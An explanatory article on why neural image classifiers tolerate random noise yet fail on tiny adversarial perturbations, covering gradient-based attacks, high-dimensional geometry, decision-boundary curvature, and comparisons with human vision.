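# Why neural networks withstand random noise but fail on small adversarial perturbations, and how human vision compares

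## The two kinds of perturbation and how to compare them

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, such as "dog" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the network's labels are mostly right on a large collection of labelled pictures. A network will often keep its answer when clearly visible random speckle covers a photograph. But a change calculated against that particular network can turn the answer into almost anything, even when the change is too faint for a person to notice. People also struggle with heavy speckle, though the faint calculated change hardly affects them.

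Researchers have studied this contrast since 2013, partly for security and partly because some vision scientists have proposed neural networks as models of human sight. They use "robust" and "fragile" for different comparisons, and a network that does well on one may do poorly on another. A study may compare a network's accuracy under two kinds of change of the same size, compare its accuracy with people's on the same pictures, or test whether it makes errors on the same pictures as people do.

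### Pictures as points, and two ways to measure a change

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes n = 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. These values are the coordinates of a point in a space of n dimensions, and n is called the input dimension. The classifier computes a score for each class from this point, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between "dog" and "cat" is the surface that separates the points classified as "dog" from those classified as "cat", where the two scores are equal. Any change to the picture moves the point, and the answer changes when the point crosses a decision boundary.

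Random noise is a change drawn without knowledge of the classifier, usually by adding an independent Gaussian value with standard deviation σ, the noise level, to every pixel value. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a given classifier answer wrongly. "Small" has two definitions here. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced a widely used algorithm for computing these perturbations, uses the term only for the smallest change that alters the label. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023) includes any change within a preset limit that produces a wrong answer. Under the first definition, the length of the perturbation is the picture's worst-case distance, which is its distance from the nearest decision boundary.

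The ℓ2 size of a perturbation is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. In a picture with only four values, the perturbation (0.01, −0.01, 0.01, −0.01) has ℓ2 size 0.02 and ℓ∞ size 0.01, while (0.02, 0, 0, 0) has the same ℓ2 size but twice the ℓ∞ size.

On the full photograph, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has an ℓ2 size of about σ√n, or 39. Its ℓ∞ size is around 0.45, because a few of the 150,528 draws fall four or five standard deviations from zero. An adversarial perturbation that moves every value by 0.01 has an ℓ2 size of 3.9, a tenth as much. Noise of that ℓ2 size would have σ = 0.01, a very faint grain. An equal-size comparison therefore compares the adversarial perturbation with noise that few people would notice. The famous demonstrations are more lopsided, because they use noise many times larger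 than the adversarial perturbation.

Neither measure captures how a viewer would interpret a change. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) compared three perturbations, each with an ℓ2 size of 3.96. One turned the image into a genuine member of another class, a random one left the class unchanged, and one produced an image that belonged to no class.

### How the puzzle arose

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a correctly classified picture x, chose a wrong label, and searched for the perturbation r of smallest ℓ2 size that made the classifier give x + r that label, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it with a standard optimiser. For every picture and network they tried, they found a perturbation that produced the wrong label. They made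 AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label several unrelated photographs "ostrich".

Their clearest numbers come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with n = 784. One small network misread 1.5% of fresh digits. An average adversarial distortion of 0.065 per pixel value (the ℓ2 size divided by √n, so that it compares directly with σ) reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.1, caused no errors on those digits, and noise with σ = 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of them. In a separate demonstration, noise with σ = 1 made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them still got the right label.

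That was hard to reconcile with most researchers' assumption that a network which generalises to new pictures must also correctly classify slightly altered versions of the pictures it trained on. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the misclassified points form pockets that are extremely rare but lie close to nearly every picture, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. They said they did not understand how often such pockets occur.

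### Following the gradient

A much cheaper recipe followed in December 2014, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It reuses the machinery of training. Training relies on an error function J, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label a low score. A procedure called backpropagation computes the gradient of J with respect to the weights, meaning how fast the error changes as each weight changes, and the weights then move so that the error falls. The same procedure can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result is a list of n numbers, each giving the rate at which the error rises as one pixel value rises. The attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the pixels so that the error grows:

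η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the weights, x for the picture, y for its correct label and ε for the permitted ℓ∞ size. The formula keeps only the sign of each gradient entry because, under an ℓ∞ limit, the best strategy is to change every pixel value by the full ε. Suppose a picture has three values, the gradient is (2, −0.5, 0.1) and ε is 0.01. The perturbation is then (0.01, −0.01, 0.01), and the error rises by about 0.01 × (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.026. All three changes increase the error, whereas with random signs their effects would partly cancel. This cancellation explains the result in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) that a random perturbation must be roughly √n times as large as the worst-case one to reach a fairly flat boundary.

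The method's best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues added a perturbation with ε = 0.007, which on that network's input scale is about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet then labelled the photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although the two versions look the same to a person.

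One step is exact only for a linear classifier, whose gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient shifts as the picture moves, so a stronger method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this version, projected gradient descent, the standard test:

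xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step length is α, and Π moves any value beyond the permitted distance from the original picture back to the limit. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" restarted the procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The error the procedure reached was almost the same every time, but any two of the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. A single picture therefore has adversarial perturbations in many different directions, even though random noise almost never matches one.

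### Why the result looks like noise

These formulas don't require neighbouring pixels to change together. People recognise objects largely by shape, using outlines that run across many pixels, and a 1% change to each pixel value is too small to reshape an outline. When someone magnifies the perturbation enough to see it, it looks mostly like fine grain.

Even a simple linear model can fail this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The most damaging perturbation for such a model under an ℓ∞ limit is given exactly by the signs of its weights, with one pattern for every 3 and the reverse for every 7. With ε = 0.25, this perturbation raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though a person looking at the pattern would not readily guess that it was related to 3s and 7s.

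The noise-like pattern of an adversarial perturbation is far from arbitrary, though. Much of it is specific to one network, but some is shared between networks. Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations against one digit-recognition network and gave the altered digits to a second network of identical design, trained on different digits. The first network got every one wrong, and the second got 5.9% wrong, compared with 2.4% under Gaussian noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size still caused under 3%. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) suggests that people miss the shared part because each network's perturbation contains its own noise and only an incomplete version of the shared pattern. Averaging the perturbations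 that many networks yield for one picture suppresses this noise, and in one example it revealed the shape of a frog.

### Three comparisons that people run together

The claim that networks withstand noise but fail on adversarial perturbations, while people don't, contains three comparisons, each of which needs its own evidence.

One comparison uses only a single network and measures how much more damage an adversarial perturbation does than random noise of equal size. A large gap does not show that the network differs from human vision, because even a linear classifier has this gap and nobody has measured the corresponding gap in people.

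Another comparison measures a network's accuracy against people's on the same noisy pictures. The result depends heavily on the network's training data. Standard networks of 2018 did worse than people in noise, while networks trained on that exact noise did better than people. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, built six artificial distortions, such as mosaics and overlaid shapes, that should be rare even in web-scale training collections. The best newer networks matched or beat the best human observers on these distortions. This result does not measure how well the same networks withstand changes computed to fool them.

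Networks and people are harder to compare under adversarial perturbation than under random noise, because an adversarial perturbation is always computed against a particular classifier. Showing people a perturbation computed against a network tests whether the network's weakness carries over to them, but not whether they have weak directions of their own. Testing that would require computing a perturbation against a person, which is difficult because researchers can't obtain a gradient from human vision and people's answers vary from one showing to the next. Wichmann and Geirhos altered a photograph of bananas so that ResNet-50, a standard network, classified it as a "baseball", a "power drill" or an "African crocodile", using perturbations with an ℓ∞ size of 0.01. They conjecture that no change so small could make a person see a crocodile. This is plausible, but they grant that, strictly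 speaking, the answer is unknown.

### Measuring what people recognise

A person with unlimited time can work out what a very poor picture shows, so the comparison with networks depends on how long people look. Experiments usually test core object recognition, the fast classification that a single glance allows. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), the observer looks at a small square for 300 milliseconds, sees the picture for 200 and a patch of noise for another 200, and then has 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 categories. The noise patch, or mask, limits the brain's chance to reprocess the picture by sending signals back to earlier stages of vision. This makes the comparison fairer, because standard networks process a picture in a single pass, in one direction.

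The forced choice also makes people and networks answer in the same categories. Many networks learn 1,000 narrow classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. These classes include over a hundred breeds of dog, where people would just say "dog". In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) therefore added up a network's probabilities for all the narrow classes in each of 16 everyday categories and took the category with the largest total as its answer. Later studies average the probabilities instead, so that categories with many narrow classes gain no advantage. Guessing is correct 6.25% of the time for both people and networks. The 2018 study collected 82,880 trials over twelve experiments, most with only five or six observers.

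Some studies give people longer to look. Li and colleagues gave their 19 participants 2.5 seconds per picture and paid a bonus for good scores. That is long enough for several eye movements, which gives people a better chance than a 200-millisecond flash would. Measured human accuracy always depends on conditions such as viewing time and incentives.

### What error consistency adds

Two observers can both score 80% and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to detect this. It takes a pair of observers, human or machine, who have classified the same pictures, and notes for each picture only whether each of them was right. Their observed agreement is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. For independent observers with accuracies p and q,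 the expected share is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Error consistency, written κ, is then

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two observers each miss 20 pictures out of 100. By chance, they would get about 64 of the same pictures right and miss about 4 of the same ones, so the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they miss 12 of the same ones, the observed agreement is 0.84 and κ is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5. A κ of 1 means they err on exactly the same pictures, 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance, and negative values mean they tend to err on different pictures.

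*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as a rate of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce the overlap, if that observer answered independently the rest of the time. In the example, that share is half.

Differences in accuracy between observers limit how high κ can go. If one observer scores 95% and the other 60%, κ cannot exceed about 0.15, even when the better one errs only where the worse one does, because they share so few errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes the low agreement between people and networks in the 2020 experiments at least partly to such differences. κ is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 pictures its 95% confidence interval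 spans about 0.2, roughly the gap between human–human and human–network agreement in an influential earlier comparison. They advise at least 1,000 trials per observer and accuracies near 75%. In their reanalysis of that comparison, which covered 52 networks, people still agreed with one another more than networks agreed with people, but many of the published differences between networks were within the margin of error.

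A high κ does not show that two observers recognise pictures in the same way, since different methods can fail on the same pictures. A low κ is more informative, provided the observers are equally accurate and there are enough trials, because observers who find different pictures hard are unlikely to be recognising them in the same way.

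## Why a random direction rarely changes the answer

Much of the contrast between random noise and adversarial perturbations comes from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. It appears in almost any classifier whose decision boundary is roughly flat near the picture, not only in neural networks. Here we measure the contrast within a single classifier by comparing how long a random perturbation must be to change the answer with the length of the shortest perturbation that changes it.

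### A flat boundary

Suppose a classifier chooses between "dog" and "cat" with a linear score,

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

and answers "dog" when the score is positive. Each weight wᵢ sets how much one pixel value counts, and the decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. A perturbation r changes the score by w·r, the sum of the products wᵢrᵢ. This sum depends only on how far r moves the picture along the direction of w, which is at right angles to the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary leaves the score exactly as it was. The shortest way across therefore runs straight along w, and its length is the worst-case distance,

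D = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

where ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length of w.

A random direction is a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point anywhere. The squares of its n components add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each square averages 1/n and a typical component is about 1/√n. This holds for any choice of axes, so it also holds for the component along w. A typical component is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.036 for a 28 by 28 digit, and 0.0026 for a photograph with n = 150,528. A random step of length 1 therefore moves the photograph only about 0.0026 towards or away from the boundary, and almost all of the movement is parallel to the boundary. To cover the distance D, a random step must typically be √n times as long as D, which is 388 times for the photograph.

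Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved this for linear classifiers. They asked how long random noise can be while changing the answer in no more than a chosen share of draws. For a share of 1%, their theorem puts that length between 0.31√n and 1.07√n times the worst-case distance, with both lengths averaged over pictures. When n is large, the component of a random direction along w is very nearly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√n, so a direct calculation narrows the range to 0.43√n. For the photograph that is 167 times the worst-case distance. The same calculation gives the share of changed answers at other noise lengths:

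| Length of the noise, as a multiple of the worst-case distance | Share of random draws that change the answer (n = 150,528) |
|---|---|
| 10 | less than 10⁻³⁰⁰ |
| 50 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100 | 0.005% |
| 200 | 2.6% |
| 388 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 35% |

The share never passes one half, because half of all random directions lead away from the boundary.

A flat boundary can explain this without the rare pockets of misclassified points that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013. The points that get the other label fill the far side of the boundary, which is half of the space. Noise ten times as long as the shortest distance to the boundary still practically never lands there, because a random direction almost never points closely enough toward the boundary.

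### A limit on each pixel value

The arithmetic changes a little when the limit applies to the ℓ∞ size. In the sign-of-gradient step, all n contributions push the score the same way, so it moves by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only ε‖w‖₂. The computed step therefore changes the total by ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ times as much as a typical random step.

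Suppose the 150,528 weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.01. Their absolute values average about 0.008, so ‖w‖₁ is about 1,200, while ‖w‖₂ is about 3.9. With ε = 0.01, random signs move the score by about 0.04, and the sign-of-gradient step moves it by 12, about 310 times as much.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi derived the general result in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018). The ℓ∞ distance from a picture to a flat boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, and when w points in a random direction, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ approaches √(2n/π) as n grows. If all the weights have the same magnitude, the ratio is √n, or 388. If the classifier uses only one pixel value, the ratio is 1, because a step with a random sign goes toward the boundary half the time and then changes f(x) as much as the computed step does.

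The ℓ2 comparison doesn't depend on the weights in this way. Even against a classifier that uses only one pixel, Gaussian noise must be about √n times as long as the worst-case distance to change the answer, because nearly all of its length goes into pixels that don't affect the score.

For Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations between pixels, Franceschi and colleagues showed that the factor is about ‖w‖₂/‖√Σ w‖₂, where the matrix Σ describes how the pixel values vary together, scaled so that the total variance is 1. Suppose the noise varies equally along k directions and not at all along the others. The factor falls to √k if w lies within those k directions, but stays near √n if w has no particular relation to them. Blotchy or streaky noise is therefore no more likely to change the answer than fine-grained noise of the same length, unless its patterns match those the classifier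 uses. Rounding errors usually don't match those patterns, and the theory correctly predicted that VGG-19, a photograph classifier, would keep its label for most pictures after coarse rounding, in many cases down to 3 bits.

### From errors in noise to the nearest error

In practice, researchers often know how many errors a classifier makes at a given noise level and want to know how far away the nearest error lies. For a flat boundary, the one number determines the other. Gaussian noise of level σ adds an independent value with standard deviation σ along every direction, including the direction of w. The dimension plays no part in this. The answer changes when the movement along w exceeds D, which happens with probability

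μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian value falls below t. Solving for the distance gives the half-space formula (a half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary):

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) asked whether adversarial perturbations are surprisingly small, given how often networks err in noise. Their example is a linear classifier that errs on 1% of noisy copies of a picture at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the picture. A typical noisy copy is σ√n away. For the small colour pictures in the standard CIFAR-10 collection, with n = 3,072, that is 5.54, or 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For the photograph with n = 150,528, it is 38.8, or 167 times. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be only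 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

The distance to the nearest error is 0.23 in all three cases. At a given error rate and noise level, a higher dimension makes the noise vector longer but doesn't bring the nearest error closer, because the extra length is parallel to the boundary.

Even a very low error rate in noise leaves the nearest error close to the original picture. At σ = 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.31. An error rate of one in a million puts it at 0.48, and one in a billion puts it at 0.60. Testing a classifier with the one-in-a-billion rate on a million noisy copies of one picture would probably reveal no errors, but an adversarial perturbation of length 0.60 would exist, less than one sixtieth as long as the noise. Moving the nearest error out to 1.0 would require an error rate below 10⁻²³.

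Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial perturbations and errors in noise have the same underlying cause, and most of the networks they measured came close to the half-space formula. Their argument explains adversarial perturbations without requiring a finely folded boundary. However, it depends on the error rate in noise, so the conclusion would not apply to a classifier that made no errors at any noise level.

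### How many random draws it would take

A tester who didn't know D might try to find it by sampling. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how badly this works. They drew perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius δ around a picture at distance D from a flat boundary, and proved that the probability of a changed answer satisfies

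P ≤ ½(1 − D²/δ²)^(n/2)

The bound is small because the bracket, though only slightly less than 1, is raised to a large power. For n = 3,072 and δ = 5D, the bracket is 0.96 and the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, so a tester would need more than 10²⁷ draws to expect one changed answer. At δ = 10D, the bracket is 0.99 and the bound is about 10⁻⁷. For n = 150,528 and δ = 10D, the bound falls to about 10⁻³²⁹. Small networks that Sutton and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 changed their answers more often than the bound allows at five and ten times the shortest perturbation found. Either the networks' decision boundaries bend towards some pictures, or the attack algorithm missed a closer point on the boundary.

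The bound applies to a single picture near a boundary and does not explain why most pictures would lie near one when the classifier is accurate. Sutton and colleagues therefore added a model of the data, in which each class fills a ball of radius 1 and the two centres are a distance 2D apart. With D = 0.05 the balls overlap almost completely, and in two or three dimensions no classifier could separate them. In high dimensions, however, a flat boundary halfway between the centres separates the classes almost perfectly. By the same 1/√n rule, a random point in a ball of radius 1 lies only about 1/√n from the centre along any given direction. Nearly every point of a class therefore lies about D from the boundary, on the correct side.

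For uniform balls with D = 0.05 and n = 150,528, their theorems give these results together:

- The classifier is almost never wrong, with an error probability below 10⁻⁸⁰.
- At least 99.97% of points have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 0.06.
- Random perturbations of radius 2.5, fifty times D, change the answer for fewer than one in four million combinations of point and perturbation.

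A model with a single flat boundary can therefore be accurate and withstand large random noise, yet fail on small adversarial perturbations. The gradient of any ordinary error function is perpendicular to that boundary, so an attacker can find the worst direction immediately. A perturbation that moves one typical point somewhat past the boundary also works on nearly every other point in its class, because those points lie on the same side at almost the same distance.

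These probabilities shrink with n only when the length of the noise stays fixed. If the noise level per pixel stays fixed while the image resolution rises, the length of the noise grows as √n, and the error rate stays at the value given by the half-space formula. Anyone who claims that classifiers resist noise better in higher dimensions therefore has to specify whether the total length of the noise or its level per pixel is held constant.

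### Curved boundaries and partly random noise

The boundary of a neural network is curved, so the √n ratio holds only if the curvature is small enough. A random perturbation that reaches a flat boundary at distance D has travelled about √n·D, almost entirely sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R). With s = √n·D, the departure is about nD²/(2R). This is small compared with D only if R is much larger than nD/2, so the boundary must be flatter when the noise has to travel further sideways.

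In 2016 Fawzi and colleagues turned this into a theorem. To measure curvature at a point on the boundary between two classes, they take the largest ball that touches the boundary there and fits inside one class's region. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller ball. If R is the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary, the boundary's curvature is κ = 1/R. A flat boundary has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit, and a boundary made of well-separated spheres of radius R has κ = 1/R.

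Their theorem also covers perturbations that are partly random and partly adversarial. Someone draws a random subspace with m dimensions, that is, all the combinations of m random directions, and an attacker then searches it for the shortest perturbation that changes the answer. With m = 1 the attacker can only scale one random direction up or down or reverse it, which is essentially random noise. With m = n the attacker has free choice and finds the worst-case distance. In between, a random subspace contains on average a fraction m/n of the squared length of w, so for a flat boundary the shortest perturbation within it has a length of about

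√(n/m) · D

For a curved boundary the same law holds, within modest constant factors, provided that

κD ≤ 0.2 · m / (ζn)

The number ζ is close to 1 once m reaches a few hundred. It is much larger for m = 1, because a single random direction may run almost parallel to the boundary.

An attacker who can use only a small fraction of the dimensions can still change the label with a small perturbation. For the photograph, one random direction requires a length of about 388D, ten random directions reduce it to 123D, and a subspace with only 1% of the dimensions (m = 0.01n) reduces it to 10D. In the example with D = 0.23, that 1% subspace requires a length of only 2.3. Spread over the photograph, this is an average change of 0.006 per pixel value, which few people would notice. Fawzi and colleagues demonstrated this with a subspace built from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN"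 and "2016", for which n/m was 228. They found a combination of these words that changed a network's label but left the picture looking the same as the original.

For m = 0.01n, the curvature condition requires a radius of about 500D, which seems modest. For a single random direction (m = 1), it requires at least 750,000D, even before allowing for ζ. With D = 0.23, that is a radius of more than 170,000, while the whole space of valid photographs measures only 388 from corner to corner. The theorem therefore guarantees the √n ratio for pure noise only when the boundary is practically flat across all possible pictures. The cross-sections that Fawzi and colleagues drew curve gently enough to meet the condition for m = 0.001n, which is still far from m = 1. Nonetheless, their measurements on four networks closely matched the √(n/m) law for subspaces down to m = 0.01n.

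The probable explanation is that the condition is stricter than necessary, because it uses the sharpest bend anywhere on the boundary. A random direction is a mixture of all directions, so its effect depends on the average bend, and bends towards the picture offset bends away from it. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature direction by direction in networks trained on CIFAR-10. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. It was also much flatter within random subspaces than within subspaces built from adversarial directions, so random noise meets a boundary that is close to flat.

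The condition also applies to each pair of classes separately, because the overall boundary can have a sharp corner where three classes meet. A condition on the overall boundary would fail at such a corner even for a linear classifier, whose pairwise boundaries are flat.

Sutton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by limiting the boundary's slope instead of its curvature. They allowed any continuous boundary whose height above a flat reference plane changes by at most L for each unit of sideways movement. Noise of length δ moves the picture sideways by almost δ, so the boundary can come closer by up to Lδ. Their guarantee is therefore meaningful only for pictures further than about Lδ from the boundary. If the noise is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the slope must stay below about 0.1.

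### When typical pictures lie against the boundary

All of these calculations assume that the picture lies some distance from the boundary. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case with no gap between the classes. They cut a ball of radius 1 in half, gave one half to each class and placed a flat boundary on the cut, which classifies every point correctly.

When two classes fill the two halves of an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, most points lie about 1/√n from the flat boundary between them. The distance that random noise of fixed length δ moves a point towards the boundary also shrinks as 1/√n, so the probability that the noise changes the answer approaches a nonzero constant as n grows. For δ = 1, that constant is one quarter. If the two halves are moved apart by any fixed distance, the probability falls exponentially with n.

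The √n ratio still holds here for each single point. The typical worst-case distance is about 1/√n, and noise √n times as long, with a length of about 1, often changes the answer. But the classifier no longer appears stable under noise of ordinary length. A classifier can keep its answer under heavy noise only if its typical pictures have some margin, and that margin may be far too small to stop an attacker. According to Sutton and colleagues, random tests miss the weakness because of such margins, whereas with no margin, a few noisy copies would reveal it.

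### A limit for errors of any shape

One result needs no assumption about the boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Ford and colleagues take from a 1975 paper by Borell, concerns any set of errors whatever, whether it is a half-space, a thin shell or a scatter of tiny pockets. Suppose a share μ of the noisy copies of a picture falls into the set, at noise level σ. Then the share of noisy copies that lie within a distance t of an error is at least

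Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ)

If μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the shape of the error set. The half-space formula gives the same expression, so a half-space reaches this limit exactly.

The name "isoperimetric" comes from an old problem about fencing a field, where a round field needs the least fence for a given area. Among sets with a given probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space has the fewest noisy copies close to its edge. Splitting the errors into many small pockets gives them more edge, so more noisy copies lie near an error. With an error rate of μ = 1% and a noise level of σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error and at least 99% lie within 0.47, although each copy is about 38.8 from the original photograph.

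The inequality limits the distance from the noisy copies to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean picture. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 38.96 of a photograph and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of 38.80, give or take 0.07, so about 1% of noisy copies would be errors. A typical noisy copy would lie 0.16 from an error, as the inequality requires, while the clean photograph would be 38.96 from the nearest one. An error rate in noise therefore implies short adversarial perturbations of the clean picture only if the boundary is roughly flat, which researchers have to check by measurement.

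The inequality is not specific to networks. It also applies to a person who makes errors in noise, provided that the person's answer depends only on the picture. It is limited as an account of everyday vision because natural photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution. Theorists have proved related results for artificial data, such as points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, where even a small set of errors lies close to most points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats these results as a warning but not as proof that robust classification of real images is impossible, because real data may lie near a much more structured surface.

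### What the ratio leaves open

The geometry sets the ratio between the worst-case distance and the distance for random noise, but not the size of either. Suppose a photograph classifier had a worst-case distance of 20, an average change of 0.05 to every pixel value. By the same ratio, random noise would need a length of nearly 7,800 to change its answer. That corresponds to σ = 20 when pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so no ordinary amount of noise would change the answer. Such a classifier would obey every formula above, yet its adversarial perturbations would be large enough to see. The √n ratio therefore explains why a classifier with a tiny worst-case distance can seem stable in noise, but not why that distance is so small that people can't see the perturbation.

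How far a linear classifier can keep pictures from its boundary depends partly on the data. In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues proved that if two classes are equally common and a linear classifier makes no errors, its average worst-case distance to its boundary is at most half the distance between the two classes' average pictures. Objects appear in many positions and poses, so these average pictures can be very similar. A linear classifier may then separate the classes perfectly using a faint difference, but it can't keep their pictures far from its boundary on average.

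They illustrated this with square pictures that each contain one vertical or one horizontal line. All pixels are slightly brighter in the vertical class and slightly darker in the horizontal class, by an amount a that is hard to see. A linear classifier that adds up the pixel values gets every picture right, but its worst-case distance is √n·a for n pixels, which is 0.1 for two-by-two pictures with a = 0.05. A classifier that multiplies pairs of pixel values can instead detect the line's orientation. It also gets every picture right, but its worst-case distance is 0.71 however small a is, and the shortest perturbation that changes its answer visibly alters the line.

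## What measurements on trained networks show

The √n ratio holds for a network only if its decision boundary is flat enough, and only measurement can show whether it is. The experiments compare random and adversarial perturbations on the same network and image, without human observers.

### Two thousand random tries per picture

Sutton and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10. They paired each of its ten classes with every other, which gave 45 problems such as "aeroplane" against "cat", and trained a separate small network on each. The networks classified 94% of new pictures correctly on average.

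In one experiment, researchers computed the gradient of the error function once for each picture that a network classified correctly. They moved the picture in that direction by 256 different lengths between 0 and 5, and recorded the shortest one that changed the network's answer. Then they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times the recorded length. They counted the picture as misclassified if any of the 2,000 changed the answer.

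They ran similar tests on Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), on German traffic signs, and on ResNet50 and VGG19, two ready-made networks for ImageNet photographs. The last three columns cover only the pictures for which they found an adversarial perturbation.

| Test pictures | n | Had an adversarial perturbation | Misclassified in noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
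| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | not tested | not tested | 1.4% |

The figures for the small pictures are medians over a selection of class pairs. Across all 45 CIFAR-10 pairs, an average of 79% of test pictures had an adversarial perturbation. These perturbations were short: the average length for a pair ranged from 0.35 for cats against dogs to 1.47 for automobiles against horses. A perturbation of length 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by about 0.018.

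The noise columns make noise look more harmful than it is, because they count a picture as a failure if the network misclassifies any of its 2,000 noisy copies. A network that misclassifies one copy still classifies the other 99.95% correctly.

### More errors than a flat boundary allows

Even so, the error rates at 10 times the adversarial length are far above Sutton and colleagues' bound for a flat boundary. The bound covers a single draw, so multiplying it by the 2,000 draws per picture gives an upper limit on the share of pictures with at least one changed answer. Their paper does not make this comparison. For CIFAR-10 at 10 times, the limit is 0.02%, but the measured rate is 40.57%. At 5 times, the limit is below 10⁻²⁴. For ImageNet at 10 times, the limit is below 10⁻³⁰⁰, but the measured rate is 1.4%.

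One possible reason is that the attack overestimated the worst-case distance because it searched in only one direction. For about a fifth of the CIFAR-10 pictures, it found no adversarial perturbation within a length of 5, which suggests that the direction was often poor.

The overestimate would not have to be large. With n = 3,072 and a flat boundary, 2,000 draws have an even chance of at least one success when the noise is about 16 times as long as the true distance. The 40.57% rate therefore requires about two fifths of the recorded lengths to be at least 1.6 times the true distance. Similarly, the rate at 5 times the recorded length requires 2.57% of the lengths to be at least 3.3 times the true distance, and the rate at 2 times requires 0.17% to be at least 8 times. Errors of this size are plausible for such a simple search.

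On ImageNet, the errors would have to be larger, but for fewer pictures. The recorded length would have to be at least 11 times the true distance for roughly 1.4% to 2.5% of photographs. The spacing of the tested lengths could explain some of these errors. The shortest length tested was about 0.02, so any photograph within 0.0017 of the boundary would get a recorded length more than 11 times its true distance.

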